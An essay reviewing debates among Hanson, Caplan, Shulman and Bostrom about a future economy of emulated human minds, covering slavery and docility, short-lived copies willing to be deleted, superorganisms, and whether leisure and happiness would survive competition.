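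Since ems reproduce by copying, sex would be optional, and some ems might suppress the desire for it. Hanson still expects most ems to want sex and lasting partners. If employers wanted more men than women, or the reverse, one partner in each couple could run faster and do more of the work. Anyone who found no partner could turn to an open-source lover.

Friendship would also survive. Employers would often copy whole teams, whose members would socialise mostly with each other, almost never break up, and retire or end together. Friends might try to keep their friendship different from the one between their copies, to show that the feeling was genuine. Rituals would come back, perhaps as group singing, and religions would have to decide what death means for a copy and who answers for its sins. Leisure would take place in very comfortable and beautiful virtual worlds, where everybody would be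 extremely good-looking.

The sense of being an individual would weaken. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan reprints a passage in which Hanson imagines a "planet" of perhaps billions of super-twins behind each member of a large clan. A member might feel like an expatriate among other clans. Hanson expects ems to put more energy into identifying with a job and a team, since their clan already defines what sort of person they are.

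Hanson doesn't expect ems to lose any major human capacity entirely, because brains are too complicated to redesign, but their interest in art, sex or parenting might weaken. He thinks the longest-lasting features would be those that support social life, embody shared standards, or are shared with most other mammals.

### Evidence from today's workers

Much of this description comes from research on what distinguishes productive people now. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says he used many dozens of articles on the correlates of productivity. His argument doesn't require a personal trait to cause productivity, because employers who copy the best workers also copy the traits that tend to accompany being a good worker.

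Selection this severe can make a weak correlation matter. If productivity follows a bell curve, a one-in-eight-million worker is about 5.2 standard deviations above average. Suppose conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, roughly what personality researchers usually report for job performance. The chosen people would then average 0.2 × 5.2, or about one standard deviation above the mean in conscientiousness, which is the 85th percentile. About one clan in seven would still be less conscientious than the average person. These estimates are guesswork, since studies of ordinary employees include almost nobody this productive.

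Even temper is probably the best-supported trait. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson summarises personality research as finding that neurotic people (those prone to anxiety and low mood) are less productive in most jobs and agreeable people more productive. He also expects ems to be old, and older people tend to be less neurotic. These findings are averages, though, so some of the thousand clans could still descend from brilliant but anxious people.

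The case for religion is weaker. Hanson lists religious people among the more productive, and he also argues from history that societies became less religious as they grew richer, so ems, who would be much poorer, should move back towards religion. Caplan objected that income has almost no correlation with conservatism, in the usual sense of the word. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had meant a particular kind of conservatism and had cited strong correlations between nations' culture and wealth. These correlations don't establish why poor societies are more religious. If the reason is fear of hunger, illness and early death, low wages alone would not revive religion among ems, who would face little of this.

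Hanson relies on history for his claims about working hours. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, or roughly six twelve-hour days. This is good evidence that ordinary people can live that way for decades, even without selection for enjoying work. It is much weaker evidence that such hours would suit the mentally demanding jobs Hanson expects most ems to have, or that they would get the most out of the hardware.

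Whether a trait causes success or only accompanies it matters more for marriage than for traits a copy keeps, because a copy starts without the original's spouse. Employers would have a reason to copy couples if marriage makes people steadier workers, but not if successful people simply find it easier to marry.

### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan agreed that owners would look for the most profitable workers, but thought Hanson had described the wrong ones. He argued that owners who could copy anyone would choose the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". When Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of the book, Caplan judged it about 80% wrong. Of the 23 passages Caplan had marked, Hanson set aside four, mostly as misreadings or quibbles about words, and found 12 real disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Half of these came from Caplan's assumption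 that ems would be like robots.

Caplan (2016) argued that ems would be docile, starting from the premise that they would be slaves. He thought that most people would not see ems as human, that the law would reflect this, and that humans would at first control whom to copy and in what conditions. He expected people to treat ems less like animals than like characters in a video game. He added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. Slave owners in the past sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, but an owner of ems could copy someone who had never been rebellious.

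Hanson answered in several posts. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he reasoned that docility could matter this much only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Slaves would then be at a disadvantage against free workers because they would either rebel often or be extremely docile, so most ems would not be slaves. He also searched for data on docility, which psychologists group under passivity. Passivity goes mainly with neuroticism, to a lesser extent with agreeableness, and with low openness. Hanson noted that only the link with agreeableness suggests higher productivity.

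This evidence is weaker than it appears, because correlations don't pass reliably from one pair of traits to another. If passivity had a correlation of 0.5 with neuroticism, and neuroticism had a correlation of −0.1 with productivity, the correlation between passivity and productivity could still be anything from about −0.9 to +0.8.

Hanson argues more persuasively that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He invited Caplan to name some who were, and complained that Caplan hadn't. Caplan could reply that the human population is large enough to supply unusual combinations of traits. If docility and ability were unrelated, about 8,000 people alive today would be in the top thousandth for both, more than enough to found 1,000 clans. But owners who chose 1,000 founders for ability alone could take the top one in eight million rather than the top one in a thousand, so owners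 who insisted on docility would give up a lot of talent. They would lose to owners who didn't insist, unless free-spirited ems were very expensive to manage.

### Pain as a motive

The dispute over slavery is also mainly about the cost of managing ems. Hanson argued that employers rarely use pain because it is a poor motivator for complex work. Caplan (2016) replied that research on motivation mostly covers people who are free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution, could not leave, and built the bomb quickly. Caplan accepted that labour camps were usually unproductive, but said this was because their purpose was to crush enemies.

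He thought copying would remove the main practical obstacle to using terror to make slaves work. An owner who doesn't know what slaves can do has to guess what quotas to set, and a quota set at the 90th percentile would mean punishing 90% of them. An owner of ems could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same from every other copy.

Hanson's fullest reply is *Oarsman Pay Parable*. A boss who can see each rower can whip the lazy ones, but a boss who sees only when the ship arrives can't tell laziness from bad weather. In complex jobs, most of what the boss doesn't know concerns local conditions, like the weather, rather than the worker's permanent ability. Suppose trials show that a lawyer can check ten contracts on a normal day and six on a difficult one, and the owner can't tell the days apart. If he punishes anything below ten, he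 punishes honest work on difficult days, but if he accepts six, the lawyer can coast on normal ones. He could give another copy of the lawyer the same contracts and compare their output, but that would double the cost, and two copies of one mind might both decide to go slowly. Resentful workers can also do damage that is hard to trace.

Ems' speed makes them harder for humans to supervise. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey calculated that an owner who checked on typical ems once a day would see them once every three or four years of the ems' time, which he compared to the supervision of sailors on the longest voyages. The day-to-day managers would have to be ems too, and he expected them to feel for their staff as human managers do.

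As Hanson says, slaves in skilled work were usually treated better than field slaves, though Caplan attributes some of the difference to sympathy. Other parts of Hanson's review are less reliable. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016) wrote that some of its statements were wrong, and disputed a passage that puts slaves at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In 1860, slaves were about a third of the population of the slave states.

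Hanson also conceded that plantation slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain, and that copies of a single productive enslaved em could fill a whole sector. The first volunteers would be high earners who expected good treatment, but this would protect their copies only as long as the law did. Hanson's argument therefore has to rest on the complexity of the work, and is weakest for simple jobs whose output is easy to measure.

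### Whether the lives would be good

Hanson expects ems to live without hunger, pain or sickness, and expects most of their jobs to be at least modestly challenging. He thinks poverty would hurt less because nearly everyone would be poor. He says that most ems would find it good to be an em, and that the em world does well when judged by how many creatures think their lives worth living.

Caplan thinks Hanson overstates the ems' quality of life, because owners could threaten them with any of the hardships they would otherwise be spared. If ems were conscious, Caplan writes, their lives would be "hard, if not hellish". He doubts that they would be conscious, so he regards the scenario as excellent news for humans. His prediction that ems would be docile also weakens his prediction that their lives would be hard, because owners would have little reason to torment perfectly docile workers.

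In passages that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, the blogger Scott Alexander warns that owners would use drugs and brain tweaks to remove sexual desire and every stray thought, until ems were "effectively inhuman". Hanson replied that a wandering mind finds hidden problems, that love and sex help people form working relationships, and that Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes long essays in his spare time, is the kind of person an em economy would copy unchanged. This is a good answer as long as owners can make only minor adjustments to a mind, but Hanson offered no assurance about what would happen if they could make larger ones.

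Hanson asks readers to see the em world as its residents would before rejecting it. The residents would probably praise it sincerely. But lenders would have chosen them for valuing life even when it is hard, so their contentment is weak evidence that most people today would be glad to live as they do.

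## Shulman's superorganisms: copies willing to be deleted

Lenders in Hanson's economy would look for people who value life even when it is hard. Carl Shulman, a researcher supported by the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought competition would also favour people who don't mind very short lives. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will give up their own existence for the group's aims. In a January 2010 Oxford seminar on the same idea, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared these groups to social insects and to the cells of a many-celled body. The more a group gains from cooperation, the more strongly selection favours members who make sacrifices for it, and Shulman thought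 emulations would gain a great deal.

### What a group gains by deleting its members

People's output varies widely over a day because of tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they produce nothing while asleep. The first gain Shulman describes comes from replacing tired copies with rested ones, an idea Sotala also described. A group would save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the state that works best, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. If a task requires background knowledge, one copy can learn it first, and later copies can start from a state saved after that. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

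Hanson's spurs, the short-lived copies in *The Age of Em*, work in much the same way. He says on the book's site that spurs do most em work and cut costs by a factor of two or three. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Hanson writes, in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's review of the book, that fatigue lowers mental performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so breaks should take up roughly a tenth of the working day. An em with a twelve-hour day would then work for 10.8 hours out of every 24. Copies that each last an hour could keep the same hardware working for all 24 hours, or 2.2 times as long. If each copy also starts at its best, the gain could approach three.

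Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once and is then copied in that rested state for every later working day, so that no copy needs to sleep. In a TED talk, transcribed on the language-learning site HOPE English, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years. But each day a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. On those figures, the copies spent about 99% of their time working.

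A drawback of the method is that whatever a spur learns on the job disappears with it. When a reader on Econlib suggested switching on an emulated chef for one recipe and then switching it off, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Shulman's later snapshots preserve some of this learning, but only what one copy can learn and pass on.

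Shulman expected larger gains from training, because each round would build on the last, while running copies at their peak would raise output only once. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one member by different methods, test them all, start the next round from the best performers and delete the rest. It could also alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some improvements would work on any mind, and rivals might obtain them. Others would depend on quirks of the person copied, and the more of these there were, the greater the advantage for a group that experimented on itself.

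A group could test a saved state's loyalties by staging situations and inspecting its software. Copies started from that state would share its loyalties at first but might change with experience, as people do, so members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before they had changed much. The group would then have any number of workers it could trust without contracts or courts. Shulman thought this would be especially valuable for guarding trained minds against piracy. Pirates would have more to gain from copying workers than any program sold today, because labour would make up so much of a business's costs.

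### Why a modest advantage could be enough

These gains would matter a great deal if pay fell to the cost of running a mind, as Hanson predicted. Suppose an hour of hardware rents for $1 and an ordinary emulation earns $1 an hour. A group whose members produce 10% more can pay up to $1.10. If it keeps renting hardware for new copies, the rent will rise towards that figure, and the ordinary emulation will lose up to ten cents an hour. At a loss of ten cents an hour, $100 in savings would last 1,000 hours.

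Shulman also expected groups to limit their own copying, because a group that multiplied without restraint would drive down wages and have no profit left for experiments. These limits would do little to protect rivals. A group would still want its rivals' jobs because it would profit from each one, and it could stop copying once it had them.

The argument is weaker if the rivals use spurs too. A clan of self-concerned ems who consider the end of a spur unimportant would get most of the benefit of working at their peak. A superorganism would then have to win through its training experiments or its savings on contracts and security, and neither Shulman nor Hanson quantifies those advantages.

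### Where the willingness could come from

Shulman thought selection could favor a kind of person who already exists. He drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is being linked to a future person by direct psychological connections, such as memories, or by overlapping chains of strong ones, rather than being the same person as them. Someone who accepts this may see little loss in being deleted if a copy made the night before carries on.

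Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman noted that this only partly supports the idea that copies would accept deletion. The person who leaves the machine is a continuation of the one who entered, whereas the copy that outlives a spur is more like a sibling who shares its past up to that morning.

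The same gap affects Hanson's favourite comparison. Hanson wrote in the 1994 essay that some people would think the end of a copy not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. But the person who forgets the party still wakes up the next day, whereas the spur does not, although someone almost identical does. Parfit's supporters and opponents disagree about whether this difference matters.

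Other people might accept deletion without settling the question. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if another copy could take up her plans and commitments. Someone who cares only about doing the most good might agree to be replaced by a copy that would do more. Shulman expected the best candidates to combine talent with some mixture of these attitudes, which the group could then strengthen by the same trial and error it used for skills.

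Even a founder who cares only about her own future selves would have a reason to make her copies care about each other as much as about themselves. Suppose A makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B cares only about B, and C only about C, they will waste resources competing with each other, which A doesn't want.

In the TED talk, Hanson predicts that ems will adopt the forgetting view "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along", and he has never claimed that it is true. If he is right, the fact that nearly all ems held the view would not be evidence that it was correct. If it were wrong, a server running hour-long spurs back to back at ordinary speed would cause 8,760 deaths a year. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson thinks typical, it would cause almost nine million.

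Workers reluctant to be deleted might be archived instead. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so a group could presumably store each spur's final state when it took back the hardware. The spur would then have to accept only a pause that might never end, which is probably easier than accepting deletion. Archiving wouldn't suit jobs such as confidential auditing, where nobody should keep the memory. But in most jobs the gain comes from reusing the processor, and erasing the record adds little. Selection might therefore weaken the fear of being stopped without requiring copies to welcome being erased.

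### A war that kills 90% of the victors

Shulman uses war to show how far such values could depart from ours. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whichever strikes first would destroy the other completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's people. If the attackers care about their own survival, the 90% chance of death gives each of them a strong reason not to strike. For a superorganism, Shulman writes, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than the deletion and replacement that happen every day, since it could soon use the spoils of war to build hardware for new copies.

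Self-concerned attackers count the people who die as losses, while the superorganism counts damage to its aims. A population that loses 90% of its members needs 3.3 doublings to recover, so in an economy that doubles every four weeks, the superorganism would be back to its old size in about 13 weeks, with its rival gone. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the other side can't bear to lose, so a threat to kill the superorganism's members would deter it much less.

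The example exaggerates the contrast in two ways. First, deleting a spur frees its hardware for the next one, but a bomb destroys the hardware, so a war would harm the superorganism far more than an ordinary day's deletions. Hanson says on the book's site that ems need not fear death but would fear war's destruction. Second, a soldier with a recent backup has no need to fear death, as Hanson observed in his 1994 essay. Self-concerned attackers who kept backups somewhere safe would therefore lose much less than Shulman supposes, so they might also be harder to deter. But even a person with a backup might object to losing home, friends and most of a city, which need not matter to a member of a superorganism.

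### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that copies with the same values could work together more easily, but he doubted that the gain would outweigh the drawbacks beyond a fairly small scale.

Hanson suspected that Shulman thought of a mind's values as a small file, so that using the same file in every part of a large system would take no more resources than using a different one in each part. He saw little reason to believe that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. If copies adapt to different jobs, their values may shift along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He added that organisms and human organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones, as when a team agrees more than a nation does. This is reasonable evidence, although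 emulations could be reset to an earlier state and the members of teams and nations cannot.

Hanson thought that resets would slow innovation. If a group allows only brief copies of one central mind, it loses what a long-serving worker learns, and there may be no way to merge the lessons of many specialists into one mind. The copy that does best across all tasks may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. He was equally doubtful about training for loyalty. Evolution has long adapted people to loyal teams, so pushing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

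His most important objection is that ordinary institutions could deliver most of the gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough from their land, and property rights and trade were enough to move land towards those who used it better. An em copy can also agree to the terms of its life before it exists, including its starting resources and that it ends when it can no longer pay its way. Ems would still need property rights against other clans, who might rob or enslave them, and applying the same rights within a clan would take little extra effort. These arrangements would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group.

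A reader who commented on the post argued that a superorganism needs each copy to put the group's orders above its own life, and that the copies could then differ about everything else. Shared values would not be enough in this view, since the group would gain nothing if every copy agreed that the individual comes first. This partly answers Hanson's worry about specialists, who could differ in skill and taste and still share one overriding loyalty. But the group would still have to check that the loyalty had survived years of specialised work.

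Hanson later conceded that where training is expensive, all the workers in some range of tasks will be copies of the same highly trained em, and that they will find it somewhat easier to agree on values. He saw no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales. In the online discussion that followed, a participant who is apparently Shulman wrote that he thought emulations probably wouldn't arrive before other forms of advanced AI, and that he had written the paper to explore what would follow if they did.

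### How much loyalty the argument needs

Shulman's claim that selection would wear away the fear of deletion requires only a little loyalty among the copies. If one spur in a hundred refuses to stop after its hour, the group loses a little hardware time before someone switches it off. Hanson had reached the same conclusion by 1994 without discussing superorganisms, and his contracts would have much the same effect. Shulman and Hanson disagree about how devoted the copies would be to each other, but both expect most of them to treat their own ending as routine.

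Protecting trained minds from pirates is far more demanding, because a single leak is enough. If a million copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of selling the group's secrets, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Copies are also likely to fail together, since whatever tempts one will tempt any other in the same situation. A group without courts would therefore need almost perfectly loyal copies, and it could never test them in every situation they would meet.

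The running time that testing adds per copy also depends on the kind of work. Suppose a thorough check of a saved state takes 10,000 hours of running time. If a million one-hour copies start from that state, the check adds 1% to their total running time. If only a hundred do, it adds 100 hours per copy. Superorganisms therefore look plausible in very large occupations made up of short, similar tasks, and much less so where each worker spends years on something nobody else does. Shulman's prediction that they would make up most of the population depends on how much of the economy is work of the first kind.

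### Greater danger and easier agreement

Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make it easier for someone to impose bad values on the whole world. A ruler could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with billions of copies made from one tested state, assign one to watch every resident, and replace the copies before their opinions changed. Unlike ordinary dictators, this ruler wouldn't depend on followers who might change their minds. The same officials could enforce a liberal constitution or, in Shulman's words, "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

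But superorganisms would also make it easier for rivals to agree on limits, or even on a single authority able to restrain competition everywhere. Shulman imagines two hostile states that want to ban a dangerous technology but don't trust each other's inspectors. They could form joint inspection teams with copies from each side, run them inside a program whose code everyone can read, and allow them to send only short, public messages, leaving little room for hidden codes. Any member of a team could raise the alarm. Regularly resetting the inspectors to an earlier saved version would erase any military secrets they had seen, so each state could let them in without helping its enemy plan an attack.

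Shulman thought that groups able to agree in this way would probably try to, because unrestrained competition would threaten them too. A group on the edge of subsistence would have to adopt any change that raised output, even at the risk of insanity or altered values, or lose its hardware to a group that did. Human values might disappear before anyone reached an agreement. To prevent this, Shulman proposed choosing, testing and raising the earliest emulations with great care, in the hope that benevolent ones would form the first superorganisms. Investors in Hanson's economy would choose carefully for a different reason, because they want copies who repay their loans, and Shulman doesn't explain who would persuade them to look for benevolence as well.

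## Bostrom's "all work and no fun": whether leisure, play and happiness would pay

Shulman feared that competition could wear away human values before anyone agreed to restrain it. Six years earlier, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had described two ways evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent beings while everything people care about disappeared. In one, minds rely on outside modules. In the other, which Bostrom called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake.

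Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, friendship, parenting and sport among the things emulated minds might lose. Like Hanson, he traces these tastes to our evolutionary past, and he sees no good reason to be confident that they will stay useful. The most successful way of life in future might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", with each worker trying to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

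Bostrom doesn't predict that this will happen. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution and technology to keep improving things because they have brought consciousness, wealth and longer lives. Some of that record may be luck. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Any observers would live on the remaining planets and, like us, look back on a long history of progress. We therefore can't infer from our history that progress was likely, and even if it was, the conditions that made play useful could end.

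### A species out of balance

Bostrom expects such a change mainly because people today don't behave in the ways selection favors. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly any man does. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, but little desire for descendants as such. Those traits used to produce plenty of descendants, until contraception made it easy to have sex without having children. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human dispositions suit conditions that no longer exist and selection hasn't had time to adjust them.

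Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are now, people would eventually come to want children more directly or to dislike contraception. A culture that encouraged large families might also spread faster than any gene. He cites findings that Catholic women have about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and that university-educated women have 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. These figures show differences that selection could act on, but not that the differences will last long enough to matter.

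Like Hanson, Bostrom expects free copying to push incomes down to near subsistence. He adds that a state that guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. If the guarantee cost 1% of output at first, the population doubled every week and the economy doubled every four weeks, the cost would exceed total output in about nine weeks. A state could pay for everyone's leisure only if it also limited copying.

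However, low income alone would not end play. Bostrom points out that our Pleistocene ancestors, who were far poorer than we are, also did many things with no obvious practical use. So disequilibrium, though a good explanation of small families, does not explain activities such as dancing.

### Hanson's dream time

Hanson made a parallel argument in *This is the Dream Time*, an essay he posted on Overcoming Bias in 2009. The title comes from the "dreamtime" of Aboriginal belief, whose events establish a society's values and laws. Hanson thought our distant descendants would look back on the present as such a time, a short period of wealth and rapid change when people could act on beliefs and values that did nothing for their survival.

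Hanson argues that our distant ancestors and our distant descendants have more in common with each other than with us. Both live near subsistence, in scattered societies that change slowly, and both behave in ways that suit their circumstances. He expects a return to subsistence because growth can't continue. If income doubled only once a century, it would multiply by about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Once growth slows, population can catch up, led by fast-growing groups like the Hutterites. Hanson allows that strong central control might prevent this return to subsistence.

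He gives several reasons why people can now behave as they do. Wealth protects them from their mistakes. Knowledge has grown so quickly that almost any idea seems possible. People also seem to try harder to impress each other in good times, because allies and a good reputation are among the few things that last into bad times, and our whole era is a good time compared with the past. Music, drugs and stories used to be occasional pleasures around a campfire, but specialists now supply them all day.

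Hanson calls all this "delusion", a word he uses both for false beliefs and for values that don't help people leave descendants. Someone who buys medicine that doesn't work has made a mistake by her own standards, because she wanted to get well, but someone who spends an evening listening to music hasn't, even if she has fewer children as a result. So even if Hanson is right about where selection leads, our descendants wouldn't necessarily see more clearly than we do. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills all mammals. It would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think its victory was good.

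A reader who commented on the essay doubted that people would stay free to reproduce, since whoever is in charge would restrict reproduction where it causes trouble. The reader expected a patchwork of crowded, poor regions and stable, comfortable ones. Bostrom discusses a similar outcome for "eudaemonic agents", beings that stay conscious and pursue worthwhile interests for their own sake. They might keep their property and survive indefinitely while making up a shrinking share of the population. He would still count this as a disaster because other agents would take over resources that could have supported better lives.

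The two writers also differ in tone. In the essay, Hanson says that people living near subsistence will be "basically happy" but gives no reason. He was less relaxed some 15 years later on Overcoming Bias, where he admitted he hadn't reflected much on how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

### Play as a peacock's tail

The usual evolutionary explanation of play and art, which Bostrom accepts for the sake of argument, is that they advertise qualities that are hard to see. Peahens prefer big tails because only a fit peacock can grow and carry one. Wit, music and lavish parties may be evidence of a quick mind, spare resources or good allies. Emulations might therefore keep playing even if play had no direct use, because those who did it well would win more contracts, loans or friends.

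Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that leisure, play and happiness would help emulated minds compete. One is that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. This is the weakest of the three, because someone would still have to decide which minds to copy, and an emulation might use displays to win over an investor. Many human displays are also aimed at allies and rivals.

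Auditing is a more serious problem. Lenders today rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and Bostrom expects that firms will one day be able to inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. A signal is reliable if faking it takes more resources than it would gain, even if sending it honestly takes few. Suppose a contract is worth 100 hours of running time to whoever wins it, and a capable mind can write an impressive poem in 30 hours while a dull one would need 150. The poem works as a signal because the dull mind would lose 50 hours even if it won the contract. But if an auditor can test a copy in one hour, the capable mind saves 29 hours by taking the test instead of writing the poem.

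Emulations would be unusually easy to audit, since a tester could run a copy on a sample of the work. But the copy's owner has to trust the tester not to keep it, whereas an emulation can show a poem to anyone without risk. Some qualities, such as loyalty under pressure, may also take years to show. Such displays might therefore survive between strangers who share no trusted auditor, though they would have a much smaller role than they do now.

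People's habits suggest that wasteful signals can also last a long time. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's later book, someone asked why people still use costly signals when better ones are available. One participant replied that people have inherited a taste for art and play that may no longer help them leave descendants. Another mentioned Caplan's view that education mostly demonstrates conformity, which makes it hard to replace, presumably because anyone who tries a new signal looks like a nonconformist. Either mechanism would delay the loss of play among emulations, but the delay would have to last through a great many rounds of copying.

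Bostrom also argues that display could survive and still be worthless. For example, the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest competed for rank at ceremonies where chiefs destroyed much of their own wealth, and young men join gangs partly to look tough. Future signals might resemble the nightingale's song or, he writes, "the toad's monosyllabic croak". Which is more likely probably depends on the audience. Copies with ordinary human tastes would still be impressed by jokes and music, while heavily altered minds might be impressed by anything.

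### Losing a taste and losing the time for it

Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares Bostrom's scenario with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. He put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The virus no longer had to infect anything or build a coat, and shorter strands copied faster, so after 74 generations the strand had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Fish that live in dark caves lose their eyes for a similar reason, though this takes thousands of years. Sotala expects minds to lose traits in the same way once technology removes the constraints that made those traits useful.

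The comparison depends on a steady supply of variants. Spiegelman's RNA made copying errors, some of which left out useless parts. Bostrom expects uploads to check every copy against the original, so random errors would be very rare. New variants could still come from learning, enhancement and combining parts of different minds, and he considers it infeasible to prevent all of these without freezing society. But if owners mostly run exact copies of human beings, the copies' taste for play can't wither as a fish's eyes do, and whether they have it depends on whom the owners chose to copy.

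A worker who still loves dancing but never has time for it would miss it, unlike one who has lost interest. Selection among scanned people would gradually favour workers who have lost interest in leisure, such as the workaholics Caplan had in mind, but until then an economy of unaltered copies could be full of workers who miss it. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom wrote little about how the workers would feel, but he examined this in detail ten years later.

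### Which mood owners would choose

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a reprinted passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks how pleasant or unpleasant an emulation's experience would be (its hedonic tone). He warns readers not to judge this by imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never see their families again. Surveys of people aren't much better as a guide. People rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and their reports of how often they have recently felt good or bad average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Bostrom distrusts the comparison partly because an emulation's circumstances would be very different, but mainly because its owners could adjust its mood directly, with digital versions of drugs or brain surgery.

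If the owners of emulations want the highest return, they will choose whichever mood gets the most work done. The emulations' happiness would then depend entirely on how happiness affects output.

One hopeful argument is that people in most times and places seem to have been at least moderately happy, so moderate happiness was presumably useful to human minds and might be useful to similar minds in future. Bostrom finds this weak, because what suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modified emulations in a virtual office. He also suggests that cheerfulness may have been a way of showing others that a person was healthy, well liked and confident. In that case people would be more cheerful than their work requires, and an emulation's owner could remove the excess without losing any useful work.

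In Bostrom's pessimistic case, happy people might waste more energy or be more prone to flights of fancy, which most employers don't want. An anxious or sullen determination to avoid mistakes might work better in most jobs. He compares the worker's life to running up a steep treadmill with aching muscles, where the next break is more than 49 years away and is also the runner's death. Life in such a world could be much worse than life in poverty was in the past.

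In the optimistic case, emulations would have the good health and cheap virtual luxury that Hanson expects. Bostrom thinks the emulation economy could be close to a paradise if the most productive state for most jobs were "joyful eagerness". He says we don't know whether either case is right, so he would like somebody to have the power to intervene if things go badly. He would also like workers to have an "escape hatch" through which they could choose death if life became permanently worse than not existing. Owners would have little commercial reason to provide one, since a worker who wants to die may still be profitable.

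In the reading group, a participant who is apparently Hanson defended the optimistic side by pointing to this luxury. Another participant answered that ems who cared about luxury would lose out to ems who gave all their attention to the job. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That is true, and the view from a virtual palace costs almost nothing to provide, but the owner loses a sixth of a worker's running time if the worker spends ten minutes of every hour looking at it.

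A pleasant mood could also survive if it were only slightly inefficient. Suppose wages settle 10% above running costs, which seems to be Hanson's guess. An emulation could then accept a mood that reduced its output by up to 9% and still pay for its hardware. It might not keep that mood, though, because a lineage that accepted a duller one could spend the 9% on more copies.

### Happiness and output in people

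Several studies have tested whether happier people work better. The cleanest are the laboratory experiments on University of Warwick students in Oswald, Proto and Sgroi's *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), which Sgroi (2015) describes in a briefing of the same name. Some students watched a ten-minute comedy clip, while others watched a calm film or nothing. Everyone then had ten minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as possible, and was paid according to the number of correct answers. Those who had seen the comedy rated themselves about one point happier on a seven-point scale and got roughly 10% more sums right. In another version, the researchers handed out chocolate, fruit and drinks worth about two dollars a head, and output rose by almost 20%. The average gain over the three randomised experiments was about 12%.

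The happier students tried more sums but were not significantly more accurate, so happiness seems to have increased their effort rather than their ability. It helped even though they worked alone with no one to impress, which is some evidence against Bostrom's suggestion that cheerfulness is mainly a display. But ten minutes is a short time and a comedy clip is a pleasant surprise, so the experiments can't show what would happen if the students felt that cheerful for years.

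A fourth experiment looked at longer-lasting unhappiness. Students who had lost a close relative or had serious illness in the family did worse at the sums, and the effect lasted about two years. These events were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the students may explain some of the effect.

The best evidence from real jobs comes from BT, a British telephone company. Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, followed about 1,800 sales workers at BT's 11 main call centres for six months from July 2017. Every Thursday, the workers rated how happy they had felt that week by clicking one of five faces in an email. The researchers compared these ratings with each worker's sales.

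Good sales can make people happy, so simply comparing happiness with sales would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked at changes in happiness caused by the weather. Bad weather near a call centre made its workers less happy, but it shouldn't have affected their sales in any other way, because customers called from all over the country and each call went to whichever suitable worker was free. When a worker's happiness rose by one standard deviation (0.95 of a point on the five-point scale), sales rose by 18% to 24%, or about four to six a week.

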